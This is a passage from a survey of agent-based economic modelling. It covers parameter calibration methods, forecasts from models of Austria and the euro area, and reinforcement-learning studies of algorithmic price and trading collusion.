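| ARCH-type model | 5 | 0.168 | 0.652 | 0.747 | 0.756 |
| Random walk, date of a sudden change | 1 | 32 | 41 | 125 | 346 |
| Random walk, volatility before and after | 2 | 0.111 | 1.204 | 0.367 | 0.097 |
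| Brock and Hommes | 2 | 0.152 | 0.159 | 0.804 | 0.557 |
| Brock and Hommes | 4 | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.852 | 0.211 |

The Bayesian method came closest in five of the seven tests. Platt attributes one of the two exceptions, the random walk's volatility, to luck. Lamperti's measure was nearly the same over a large region, so the search program could stop almost anywhere in it, and the other search program ended up with an error of 0.787. Adding a constant to every observation also left Lamperti's measure unchanged. In the most relevant test, with four parameters of an actual agent-based model, the Bayesian method did worse than both Lamperti's measure and simulated moments, so its advantage for such models is less clear than the overall score suggests.

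Platt then applied the Bayesian method to the British housing model. With four free parameters, the estimates were reasonably close. With 19, the method estimated 11 to within 15% of the range searched and missed the other eight, five of them by more than 35%. Guessing the middle of every range would get about six within 15%, if the true values were spread evenly. The method did better than that, but a central bank could not rely on such estimates. Platt used only one of the model's output series, and using more would probably help.

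### Surrogates

Modellers can save time by running the simulation less often and relying on a surrogate, a statistical approximation that uses the parameters to predict the model's output or how far that output is from the data. They run the simulation at a few scattered parameter settings, fit the surrogate to the results, and use it to decide which settings to simulate next.

Suppose a model has one free parameter, and its distance from the data is 9 when the parameter is 0.2, 3 when it is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8. The parabola through these points is lowest at 0.575, where the predicted distance is 2.75. The modeller runs the model at 0.575, adds the result to the points, and fits the curve again. One of Platt's two search programs worked this way, with a more flexible curve.

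In 2018 Lamperti, Andrea Roventini and Amir Sani proposed using machine learning for the surrogate, which lets it represent more complicated relationships. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines this approach with genetic algorithms and with particle swarms, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. A surrogate reduces the computation a search needs but cannot add information. If the distance is the same over a large region, as with Lamperti's measure on the random walk, a good surrogate will be flat there too. A surrogate can also miss a sudden change between the settings it was trained on, such as the leverage cycle that appears at full size once banks borrow slightly more.

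### Neural posterior estimation

Dyer and colleagues turned the problem round. Instead of learning what data a given set of parameters produces, their neural networks learn which parameters probably produced a given set of data:

1. Draw many parameter settings from the prior.
2. Simulate the model once with each.
3. Train a network to take the simulated data and return a probability distribution over the parameters.
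4. Give the trained network the real data.

The network can learn its own summary of the data during training, so the modeller does not have to pick moments, and it can use the order of observations. Once trained, it can handle new data without further simulations. If the modeller has data from only one market, training in rounds can reduce the number of simulations needed, because each round mainly simulates the settings that look plausible so far.

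In a variant called neural ratio estimation, the network learns to distinguish genuine pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones. If it gives a pair an 80% chance of being genuine, the data make those parameters 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as plausible as they were under the prior.

Dyer and colleagues compared both methods with the smoothed histogram on models simple enough that the correct posterior can be calculated. The table shows how far each estimated posterior was from the correct one. The first two rows use the Brock–Hommes model with four free parameters, and the last uses a standard formula for three asset prices.

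| Test | Smoothed histogram | Neural posterior | Neural ratio | Simulations (histogram / neural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brock–Hommes, strong response to profits | 0.690 | 0.477 | 0.241 | 150,000 / 10,000 |
| Brock–Hommes, weaker response | 0.304 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 150,000 / 10,000 |
| Three asset prices | 0.364 | 0.099 | 0.107 | 1,000,000 / 1,000 |

The neural methods were more accurate in every row and needed far fewer simulations, but learned summaries did not always help. In the first row, neural posterior estimation did better with ten hand-picked statistics (a distance of 0.336) than with learned summaries. In the second, the same statistics gave a distance of 0.306, no better than the histogram.

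For most agent-based models nobody knows the correct posterior, so Dyer and colleagues also recommend a check that doesn't require it. The modeller repeatedly draws parameters from the prior, simulates data and estimates the posterior. If the method is accurate, the drawn value of a parameter should fall below the estimated median half the time, in the lowest tenth of the estimated posterior a tenth of the time, and so on. They did this 5,000 times for a version of Franke and Westerhoff's model with three free parameters. Both neural methods mostly passed, with a slight bias for the parameter that controls how strongly traders respond to wealth. The same check with the older method could take around 100 million simulations.

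These results improve greatly on earlier methods, but they come from models with three or four free parameters. Researchers have since used neural estimation in other settings, including a job market model in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026).

### Differentiable models

Engineers can train neural networks with billions of parameters because they can calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Without gradients, a modeller has to change one parameter at a time and rerun the simulation, so a model with 30 parameters takes at least 31 runs. Automatic differentiation, the technique used for neural networks, applies the rules of calculus to every step of a program and can calculate the effects of all 30 parameters from one run.

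Agents' discrete choices make it hard to use slopes to fit a model. A worker who wants a wage of at least 10 rejects 9.99 and accepts 10.00. At almost any wage, a tiny change doesn't affect the decision, so the slope is zero and gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the wage. Modellers can replace the jump with a smooth curve, so that the worker might accept 9.90 with a probability of 45% and 10.10 with a probability of 55%. But a gentle curve means the worker no longer behaves as the modeller intended, and a steep one makes the slopes erratic.

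In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) made Axtell's model of firms, Sugarscape and an epidemic model differentiable. Their version of Axtell's model has eight parameters, which describe the distributions of workers' tastes and initial effort and of firms' productivity. Workers choose the best firm available, which creates the kind of jump that blocks gradients. With gradients, the researchers estimated the parameters of all three models more efficiently than with equivalent gradient-free methods. One run also showed how sensitive the results were to every parameter.

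Differentiable models can be very large, so speed matters. *Bayesian calibration of differentiable agent-based models* (2023) reports that such programs can simulate a million agents in a few seconds on ordinary hardware. But Quera-Bofarull and colleagues also found that gradients can be unreliable, particularly when a model behaves very differently from a version that replaces each agent's contacts with an average. This is a problem for economists, who use agent-based models largely to study effects that averages leave out.

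### Parameters that change

Most comparisons of these methods assume that the parameters stay the same throughout the data, although traders can become more cautious after a crash. *Online Regime-aware Calibration for Black-box Social Simulators via Posterior-assisted Evolutionary Dynamic Optimization* (2026) considers the harder case in which the parameters change. Its test data come from the Brock–Hommes model and from a simulated order book with 125 traders who supply orders and 125 who take them. The order book's six parameters, which include the chance that a trader cancels an order, change five times during a run. The estimation program is not given the times of these changes.

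*EvoMarket* (2026) describes a different way to keep a simulated order book close to a historical one. Whenever the two diverge, the program calculates which extra orders would close the gap and adds them to the simulation. This avoids thousands of separate runs, and the result may be useful for testing a trading strategy in realistic conditions. But the match is useless as evidence about the simulated traders' rules, because the extra orders would also correct the output of traders who behave absurdly.

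Other researchers have focused on which parameters matter. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) examines how the influence of parameters changes during a run of a model descended from that of Dosi and colleagues. A parameter with little influence is hard to estimate, but for the same reason an error in it may do little harm, at least under the policies the modeller has simulated.

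### What no estimation method can identify

Some parameters cannot be separated even with unlimited price data. In the Brock–Hommes model, suppose information is free and traders become twice as risk-averse, which doubles *λσ*². Each trader then holds half as many shares and makes half the profit or loss, but the price stays the same because their holdings still add up to zero. If traders also respond twice as strongly to profits, which doubles *β*, they switch forecasts exactly as before. Traders with *λσ*² = 1 and *β* = 4 therefore produce the same prices as traders with *λσ*² = 2 and *β* = 8. Data on trading volume could distinguish them, because the more risk-averse traders exchange half as many shares.

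More often the parameters can be told apart in principle, but the data contain little information about them. In Dyer and colleagues' second Brock–Hommes test, which used 100 observations, even the correct posterior was spread widely over the two trend-following parameters, so a method that estimated them precisely would have been wrong.

Different rules can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose all households have the same income. In one model, each household spends 80% of it. In another, half the households spend everything and half spend 60%. Total spending is 80% of income in both models every year, so a longer record of total spending wouldn't help. But if the government gives 100 to each household in the group that spends everything, the second model predicts that each will spend 100, while the first predicts 80. A survey of individual households would quickly show which model is right.

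Individual data can also leave it unclear whether a group changes how its members behave or attracts people who already behave that way, a problem economists associate with Charles Manski. In Axtell's model, people work less when they join a large firm. If a survey found that people in some firms work less than people in others, the firms might have made them lazy, or lazy people might have chosen the same firms. A modeller who cannot tell which explanation is right may give the agents the wrong rule and still match every worker's hours. Experiments that assign people to groups at random avoid this problem.

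Every posterior also depends on the assumption that the model's rules are correct. Platt and Dyer and colleagues tested their methods on data simulated from the same model they were estimating, but no real economy follows any model exactly. If the rules are wrong, more data usually make the estimates more precise without making them correct. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues use a generalised form of Bayesian estimation that is less sensitive to such errors, but it cannot find rules that researchers have not already specified.

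The hardest case is behaviour under an untried policy. If a country's unemployment benefits have always been about half the wage, its data contain almost no information about who would look for work if benefits equalled wages. Dosi and colleagues' model could fit those data perfectly and still be wrong about the last row of its policy experiment. Evidence has to come from a country that changed its benefits, or from an experiment that pays people to choose between work and leisure.

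## Forecasting with agent-based models, 2019 to 2026

A forecast has to start from the actual economy at a given date, such as the end of 2010, whereas Lengnick could give his households and firms arbitrary amounts of money and discard the first 1,000 simulated months. Every agent needs a starting state, and these states must be consistent with one another. For example, the workers at all the firms must add up to national employment, and every loan must appear in both a borrower's books and a lender's. Few of these individual figures are public. Axtell and Farmer called setting the starting states an open problem.

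### A copy of Austria

In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) built what they believe is the first agent-based model that can compete with standard models in forecasting a whole economy. It has an agent for each of Austria's 8.8 million people and each of its more than half a million firms, which span 62 industries. It also includes government bodies, a single bank, a central bank and foreign buyers. The model runs in quarterly steps.

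Most of the model's parameters come directly from official statistics. The census gives the number of people in and out of the labour force, and business statistics give the number of firms in each industry. Input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, show what a firm needs to make its product. The team calculated tax rates by dividing total tax by total income, so everyone in the model pays income tax at 21%, although real rates in Austria rise with income. They used statistical estimation only for what the model doesn't explain, such as trends in exports and government spending.

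Hommes and Poledna (2023), in *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, spell out how the same procedure sets starting states in a later model of the euro area:

1. Draw the size of each firm at random from a power law, so that a few firms are very large and employment adds up to the industry's total.
2. Multiply the firm's workers by the industry's output per worker to get its output. Then calculate its capital, assuming that it uses 85% of its capacity.
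3. Share out the total debt of all firms in proportion to their capital, and their total deposits in proportion to their operating profits.
4. Share out households' total savings and housing in proportion to income.

If all firms together own capital worth 1,000 billion and owe 400 billion, a firm with capital of 20 million starts with a debt of 8 million. The totals match the national accounts, so the simulated economy begins with the right GDP, total debt and industry sizes. But the procedure doesn't show how debts and savings are really distributed. It gives every firm a debt of exactly 40% of its capital, and it gives two people with the same income the same savings. In reality, some firms are much deeper in debt than others, and those are the most likely to fail in a recession.

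### Forecasts inside the forecast

At the start of each simulated quarter, the agents forecast total output and inflation. For output they use the rule

log *Y*ᵉ = *α* log *Y* + *β*,

where *Y* is last quarter's output and *Y*ᵉ the output they expect now. They re-estimate *α* and *β* every quarter. Economists call this a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), because it predicts a variable from nothing but its own last value. Random shocks then move the forecasts up or down a little.

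A firm that faced demand for 1,000 units last quarter and expects growth of 0.5% plans to make 1,005. It needs workers, materials and capital in fixed proportions, so if it has materials for only 990 units, it makes 990. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income. Buyers pick sellers at random, but larger firms and firms with lower prices are more likely to be picked. The forecast is the average of 500 runs, each covering up to 12 quarters.

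All agents share the same two forecasts. Poledna and colleagues defend the rule as a way to choose among the many possible models of bounded rationality. They argue that people can't work out how a complicated economy functions but can learn the simple rule that best fits what they have seen. The choice of rule has a large effect on the results. In Austrian data *α* is close to 1. If it is exactly 1 and *β* is 0.005, all firms expect growth of about 0.5% and plan to produce that much more, and output does grow by 0.5% unless they run short of something. Because the agents' forecast is largely self-fulfilling, the model should forecast GDP much as an AR(1) would.

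### How large the errors were

The team tested the model by starting it from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019 and comparing its forecasts with what happened. They did the same with a VAR, an AR(1), a DSGE model of Austria and the euro area, and a vector error correction model (VECM), a relative of the VAR in which some variables keep a stable long-run relationship. The table shows the root mean squared error for GDP, in per cent, which is a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. The figures for the VECM, DSGE and agent-based models are calculated from the percentage gains and losses in the paper.

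| Quarters ahead | VAR | VECM | AR(1) | DSGE | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.12 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

At the three-year horizon, the agent-based model's error is 49% smaller than the VAR's, but the VAR was a weak benchmark. The AR(1), which uses only Austria's past GDP, did about as well as the agent-based model at every horizon, and the VECM did better than either. The 49% gain is also not statistically significant, because the 39 forecasts overlap and so provide little independent evidence.

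For other variables, the next table shows how much smaller (+) or larger (−) the errors were than those of an AR(1).

| Variable | Agent-based: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | DSGE: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | −0.2% | +1.5% | +0.2% | −13.6% | −9.6% | −14.9% |
| Household consumption | −16.1% | −2.0% | +19.7% | +7.7% | +30.5% | +49.0% |
| Investment | −3.7% | −4.6% | −5.7% | −1.6% | −10.5% | +0.4% |
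| Interest rate | −3.6% | +2.1% | −0.3% | −147.8% | −201.3% | −180.4% |

The DSGE model was better at forecasting consumption but very bad at forecasting interest rates, which were near zero for much of the period. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. The results support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that the agent-based model can compete with the standard ones, which was progress for a method that critics had dismissed as unable to forecast at all.

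The agent-based model can also forecast individual industries, with mixed results. Its forecasts for construction were more accurate than a VAR's at every horizon. For real estate, its error three years ahead was almost four times the VAR's, which the team attributes to how statisticians estimate the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because they rely on the final, revised statistics and on Austrian input-output tables that come out four or five years late. The tests are out-of-sample in that the models used no data on quarters after the starting one, but a forecaster working in 2010 would have had worse data on that year.

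In another test, the team gave the models the actual figures for exports, imports and government spending over the forecast period. The agent-based model's three-year error for GDP dropped from about 3% to 1.3%, slightly less than that of a VAR with the same information. Such runs are reconstructions, since no forecaster knows future exports. They help check how the simulated economy responds to events, and they suggest that much of the error in forecasting a small trading economy comes from the difficulty of predicting events abroad.

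### Forecasts made during the pandemic

In April 2020 the team published a forecast of Austria's GDP for that year. They assumed that the lockdown would last until mid-May, used unemployment claims to estimate how hard it had hit each industry, and took the fall in foreign trade from a scenario by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The model predicted that GDP would shrink by slightly more than 6%, and it shrank by 6.6%.

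This is better evidence than any test on old data, but it is a single number, and some of the accuracy was luck, because Austria locked down again in November, which the forecast had not assumed. The size of the initial shock was also an input. From that input, the model calculated how the damage would spread from closed hotels and shops to their suppliers and workers, and how far the government's wage subsidies would limit it. In the simulation, firms' profits fell by almost twice as much as wages in percentage terms.

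Anton Pichler, Doyne Farmer and co-authors made a similar forecast for the United Kingdom. In May 2020 they predicted that output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019, and the official estimate was later 22.1%. The Bank of England had expected a fall of about 30%. Their model has one representative firm per industry, so it is only loosely agent-based, but like Poledna's it lets shortages spread without assuming that markets clear.

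Pichler and his co-authors also relaxed the assumption that firms need all their inputs in fixed proportions. If every input is essential, a steelworks that can't hire management consultants has to shut down, and the simulated economy shrinks far too much. They asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for a few months, and let firms in the model keep producing without the rest.

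### Three crises in the euro area

The tests on Austria began in 2010, after the financial crisis. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) address the harder question of whether an agent-based model could have predicted the crisis. The figures below are from the paper's 2023 working version, so the published figures may differ slightly.

Their model represents the euro area with one agent per thousand people or firms, which gives about 343,000 people and 23,000 firms. The main addition is a financial accelerator. The bank lends each firm up to a fixed share of the market value of its capital. Suppose the share is 60%, and a firm has capital worth 100 and a debt of 57. It can borrow 3 more. If the price of capital goods falls by 10%, its capital is worth 90 and its limit drops to 54, so it can't borrow more and has to cut investment. Firms that make capital goods then sell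 less, prices fall again, and more firms reach their limits.

Agents also forecast differently from those in the Austrian model. They combine past growth, inflation and interest rates with what they know about government spending and exports.

The table compares errors for GDP with those of an AR(1), where + again means a smaller error.

| Period | Model | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
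|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | Agent-based | +5.4% | +30.4% | +57.1% | +70.3% |
| 2005–2019 | DSGE | +9.5% | +34.0% | +53.8% | +69.4% |
| Great Recession | Agent-based | −31.6% | −1.5% | +34.6% | +53.8% |
| Great Recession | DSGE | −20.1% | +21.6% | +39.7% | +50.4% |
| Debt crisis | Agent-based | −8.2% | +21.3% | +44.9% | +48.6% |
| Debt crisis | DSGE | −43.2% | −64.9% | −50.0% | −37.3% |

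The agent-based model's out-of-sample GDP forecasts clearly outperform the benchmarks only in the debt crisis, although the published abstract reports that the model's forecasts outperform them. Over the whole period, the agent-based and DSGE models forecast GDP about equally well. In the Great Recession, the DSGE model did better than the agent-based model up to two years ahead, and a plain VAR did better up to a year ahead.

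Hommes and Poledna started the agent-based model from data for the end of 2006 and ran it for three years. It produced a recession without any outside shock, because firms reached their borrowing limits, but the recession was milder than the real one. The DSGE model and the AR(1) predicted steady growth, as did the agent-based model when they removed the accelerator. When they kept the accelerator and added the actual collapse in exports to the agent-based model, its annual GDP matched the data almost exactly.

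Only the first of these runs resembles a forecast. The run with actual exports is a reconstruction, because nobody in 2006 knew that world trade would collapse. Even the first run doesn't count as a warning, because Hommes and Poledna added the accelerator long after the 2008 credit crunch, when they almost certainly knew which mechanism was needed. A model that predicted recessions too often would also have looked good in 2006, but the accelerator reduced the average error for GDP over 2005 to 2019, so it doesn't seem to have caused many false alarms.

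Hommes and Poledna treated the debt crisis in the same way. Starting from the end of 2010, the DSGE model and the AR(1) predicted growth of around half a per cent a quarter, but the euro area had eight quarters of zero or negative growth from the spring of 2011. The agent-based model captured the stagnation. Feeding in actual government spending improved the match only a little, so they conclude that firms' weak finances mattered more than austerity. This holds for their simulated economy, but a model in which public spending affects demand differently could give the two causes different weights.

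Their account of COVID-19 is entirely a reconstruction. They started from the end of 2019 and imposed the lockdowns industry by industry, and the model reproduced the deep recession and quick recovery. When they added disrupted trade and extra government spending, it also reproduced the persistent inflation. Firms in the model raise prices for two reasons, higher costs and higher expected inflation, and the effects multiply. If costs push a price up by 3% and the firm expects inflation of 2%, the price rises by 1.03 × 1.02 − 1, or about 5.1%. Agents then see higher inflation and raise their expectations.

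### What the agents contribute

In *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) independently rebuilt the Austrian model and got very similar forecast errors. Successful replication is valuable in this field because programs often contain unexpected features, as the Santa Fe market's did.

They then adapted the model to Italy. Italy publishes fixed-asset data for only 47 of the 62 industries the model needs, and it had input-output tables only for 2010 and for 2015 onwards, so they filled the gaps with estimates. The Italian model was worse than an AR(1) or a VAR at forecasting GDP up to a year ahead and slightly better after that. It missed the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. Whatever the starting date, it soon settled on much the same average forecast, whether Italy was in a boom or a slump.

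Di Domenico and colleagues also varied the number of agents. Simulating everyone individually made no meaningful difference to accuracy. With one agent per person, the Austrian model's error for GDP one quarter ahead was 7.8% smaller than an AR(1)'s. With one agent per 100,000 people, or about 90 simulated inhabitants, it was 9.0% smaller. Three years ahead, the two versions' errors were 2.9% and 4.9% larger than the AR(1)'s.

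They attribute this to the agents being so similar. All firms in an industry have the same technology, all households spend the same share of their income, and everyone makes the same forecast. Buyers can also search until they find what they want, so chance meetings seldom matter. As a result, almost no information is lost by averaging over the 100,000 people in the model. In 50-year runs, the growth of the simulated economy depended heavily on exports, imports and public spending, which the modellers set from outside the model. Di Domenico and colleagues conclude that the model works mainly as a macroeconometric model and that its agent-based part is underdeveloped.

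The expectation rule mattered more than the number of agents. When agents applied the AR(1) to output growth instead of the level of output, the error in GDP forecasts one quarter ahead fell by 28.7%, but forecasts two to three years ahead got worse. Having firms expect demand to stay at last quarter's level or follow its trend changed little overall.

If a model with 90 agents forecasts as well as one with 8.8 million, accurate forecasts can't confirm that the 8.8 million agents behave like real Austrians. The euro area results are more encouraging, since removing one rule about borrowing made a recession disappear. But that rule could probably also produce a recession in a model with far fewer agents.

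### A forecast from one table

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) examines how simple an agent-based model can be and still forecast competitively. The model includes only production in fixed proportions, prices that buyers and sellers adjust in pairs, firms that grow and disappear, and an input-output table.

*The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) reports results for a model of this kind, in which each agent is a firm in one of 64 industries. The model forecasts each year's GDP from the previous year's table, using no earlier data and no estimated parameters. The comparison table shows its average error for Austria over nine years, in percentage points, beside those of the Austrian research institute WIFO and the European Commission.

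| | One-table model | WIFO | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine years | 1.22 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Years without a crisis | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Outside crises, the model was slightly more accurate than professional forecasters who had far more information. That is remarkable if it holds up elsewhere, but the comparison favours the model. Forecasters don't know in advance which years will be free of crises, and over all nine years the model was the least accurate. The professionals also published their forecasts in time to be useful, whereas the model relies on input-output tables, which usually appear years late. Calm years are also easy to forecast, because growth is seldom far from its average.

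### More varied agents, and what central banks do with them

Farmer's group at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking instead made the agents more varied. In 2024, Samuel Wiese, Farmer and co-authors extended the Austrian model with a housing market and with households that differ in income, wealth and spending. They also re-estimated its parameters with Bayesian methods, and reported better forecasts for Canada than those from the original model or an AR(1). *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) describes the extended model as a prototype that covers every OECD country. It proposes using the model to study how British climate policies would affect people with different incomes.

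Central banks have been interested in these models from early on. Austria's central bank helped fund the work of Poledna and colleagues. Hommes, Poledna and economists from the Bank of Canada built CANVAS, that bank's agent-based model. BeforeIT.jl, which is associated with the Bank of Italy, is a free version of the Austrian model, written by Aldo Glielmo, Mitja Devetak, Adriano Meligrana and Poledna in the programming language Julia. It runs much faster than the original code, which makes it easier for other researchers to check the model or change its rules.

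So far, central banks use these models mostly for scenarios, such as what happens to each industry if exports fall or how long inflation lasts if energy costs jump. This fits the evidence, because an AR(1) model forecasts headline GDP about as accurately and runs in a second, but it can't show which industries a lockdown would hurt or who would lose their job.

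## Reinforcement learning agents, 2020 to 2026

Agents in the forecasting models follow rules that their modellers wrote. In reinforcement learning, the modeller decides what an agent can observe, what it can do and what earns it a reward, and the agent learns its own rule by trial and error. Axtell and Farmer thought it too early to judge what deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would add to agent-based models. Researchers have since trained simulated sellers, traders, workers and a tax authority, though much of the best evidence comes from studies that use a simpler method called Q-learning.

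### How Q-learning works

The Roth-Erev rule strengthens actions that paid off immediately. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, also considers where an action leads. The agent keeps a table with a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every situation *s*. The number estimates the total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the agent updates one number in the table:

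new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *π* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest number in the table for that situation. The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves, and *δ* sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose a firm's estimate for charging 1.78 is 5. It charges that price, earns 0.3, and moves to a situation where its best estimate is 6. If *δ* is 0.95 and *α* is 0.15, this experience gives a value of 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6 for charging 1.78, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15. The rest of the table stays the same. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes has to choose at random, or it would never find out whether another action is better. Modellers normally reduce this random exploration over time.

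The tables soon become very large. If two firms choose among 15 prices and remember only the last period's, each faces 225 situations and needs a table of 3,375 numbers. With four firms, each needs more than 750,000. A neural network replaces the table with an adjustable formula, so experience with a price of 1.78 also changes the estimate for 1.74. This can speed up learning and gives the agent an estimate for situations it has never met. But the modeller also has to choose the network's size and structure, usually without an economic reason to prefer one design.

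Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, a single Q-learner finds the best policy. One condition is that its environment follows fixed rules, which is no longer true when a second learner is present. While a rival is pricing at random, a firm does best by maximising its current profit, since nothing it does affects the rival's next price. Once the rival starts to react, that policy is no longer best, and when the firm adjusts, what the rival has learned becomes out of date too. No general theorem guarantees that several Q-learners will converge, so researchers have to run simulations to find out whether they do.

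### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had algorithms set prices for two firms that sell similar products and have a cost of 1 per unit. Each period, both firms choose one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. If they competed for a single period, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. Each algorithm receives only the last pair of prices and its own profits, and cannot communicate with the other. Each run continued until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, and there were 1,000 runs for each setting.

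Nearly all runs stabilised, usually with prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. This figure fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The table shows a typical response when both algorithms had been charging 1.78. The prices are approximate averages, and the profits follow from the paper's demand formula.

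| Period | Firm forced to cut | Its rival | Profit of the firm forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

A firm that cuts its price gains 0.03 and then loses 0.07, and prices usually take five to seven periods to recover. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When Calvano and colleagues had the algorithms give little weight to future profits, or removed their memory, most of the extra profit disappeared. Economists would expect this if the threat of retaliation were keeping prices up, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude.

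### A century of hourly prices

With mid-range settings, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to learn. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 97 years and would set about 100,000 prices at random, which no manager would allow. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but Calvano and colleagues found that when they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but with hourly price changes that could still take years.

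Faster algorithms weaken the objection. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment by Hettich in which neural-network algorithms learned to charge high prices sooner than Q-learners, though their final profits were slightly lower. When Hettich matched a network against an ordinary Q-learner, the network exploited it instead of cooperating. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a firm cannot learn to collude from a rival that prices at random, because such a rival never punishes anyone. Much of the long exploration phase may therefore be unnecessary. The study's more advanced algorithms learned much faster than Calvano's, but only in some runs.

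The results also depend on how the algorithms explore. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners that explore enough do not collude. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found another cause of high prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes it as asynchronous updating, which means that Q-learning revises its estimate only for the price it has just charged. When the three researchers let short-sighted algorithms also work out what every other price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

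### Retaliation or just a way back

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) stresses that high prices alone don't prove collusion, so it matters whether the algorithms really punish price cuts. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in Calvano's market and then switched learning off. Prices were again high, on average 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A one-period price cut again triggered a price war and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

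But a forced price rise set off much the same price war, even though it did the rival no harm. After learning stops, each algorithm's price depends only on the last pair of prices, so the two firms follow a fixed path through the 225 possible pairs. In 89% of cases, every path led to the same final prices or cycle, so the firms would return there after any disturbance, whether or not anyone had cheated. A strategy that punishes every departure could still deter cheating, so this test doesn't settle whether the price war was a punishment.

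In the more damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each trained rival. A firm could anticipate the rival's reactions and keep adjusting its price, rather than cut it once and return to its old strategy. This would raise profits by 17.5% on average, and both firms were already doing the best they could in only one pair. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their runs were in equilibrium along the path the firms followed, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that check covered only single changes of price. They also trained five pairs until their strategies stabilised, as Calvano and colleagues had, and the best plan still raised profits by 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how large the gain usually is, but the claim that retaliation makes cheating unprofitable now looks doubtful.

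When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-paired the algorithms without letting them learn again, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so the high prices depended on the two algorithms having learned together. High prices also held up less well than Calvano and colleagues had found when firms had more prices to choose from. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, the index was 0.24, which corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 37%, compared with 70% in the earlier study. Different training times may explain the gap.

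### Traders who learn to hold back

Informed traders can raise their joint profits by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 1 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by 0.1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 shares, the price rises by 0.67, and each earns 1.11. If each buys only 2.5, the price rises by 0.5 and each earns 1.25. But either could then earn more by buying more while the other still buys 2.5.

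In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two Q-learners in a market with "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news. A market maker sets the price after seeing total orders. Each learner knows the current asset's value and remembers the last asset's value and price. The learners earned profits above the competitive level in two ways.

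When there is little noise and many investors ignore news, last period's price reveals whether someone traded too much. The algorithms trade cautiously as long as prices respond moderately to news, and trade aggressively for about two periods after a large response. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders. Very small orders had no effect on later trading, while three larger sizes all caused similar reactions, as would be expected from a strategy with a trigger. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, or three-quarters of the possible gain.

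When there is a lot of noise, it is hard to infer from the price what the other trader did, but profits are high for a different reason. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading 8, the algorithm has estimated both correctly, its learning rate is 0.1, and it gives no weight to future profits. If one aggressive trade loses 40, the estimate for aggressive trading falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. The algorithm switches to cautious trading and, without much exploration, the low estimate is never corrected. If the trade had instead earned 60, the estimate would have risen to 15, and the algorithm would have kept trading aggressively until ordinary results brought it back down. Only the errors caused by bad luck therefore last, and they lead both algorithms to give up aggressive trading, which raises the profits of both.

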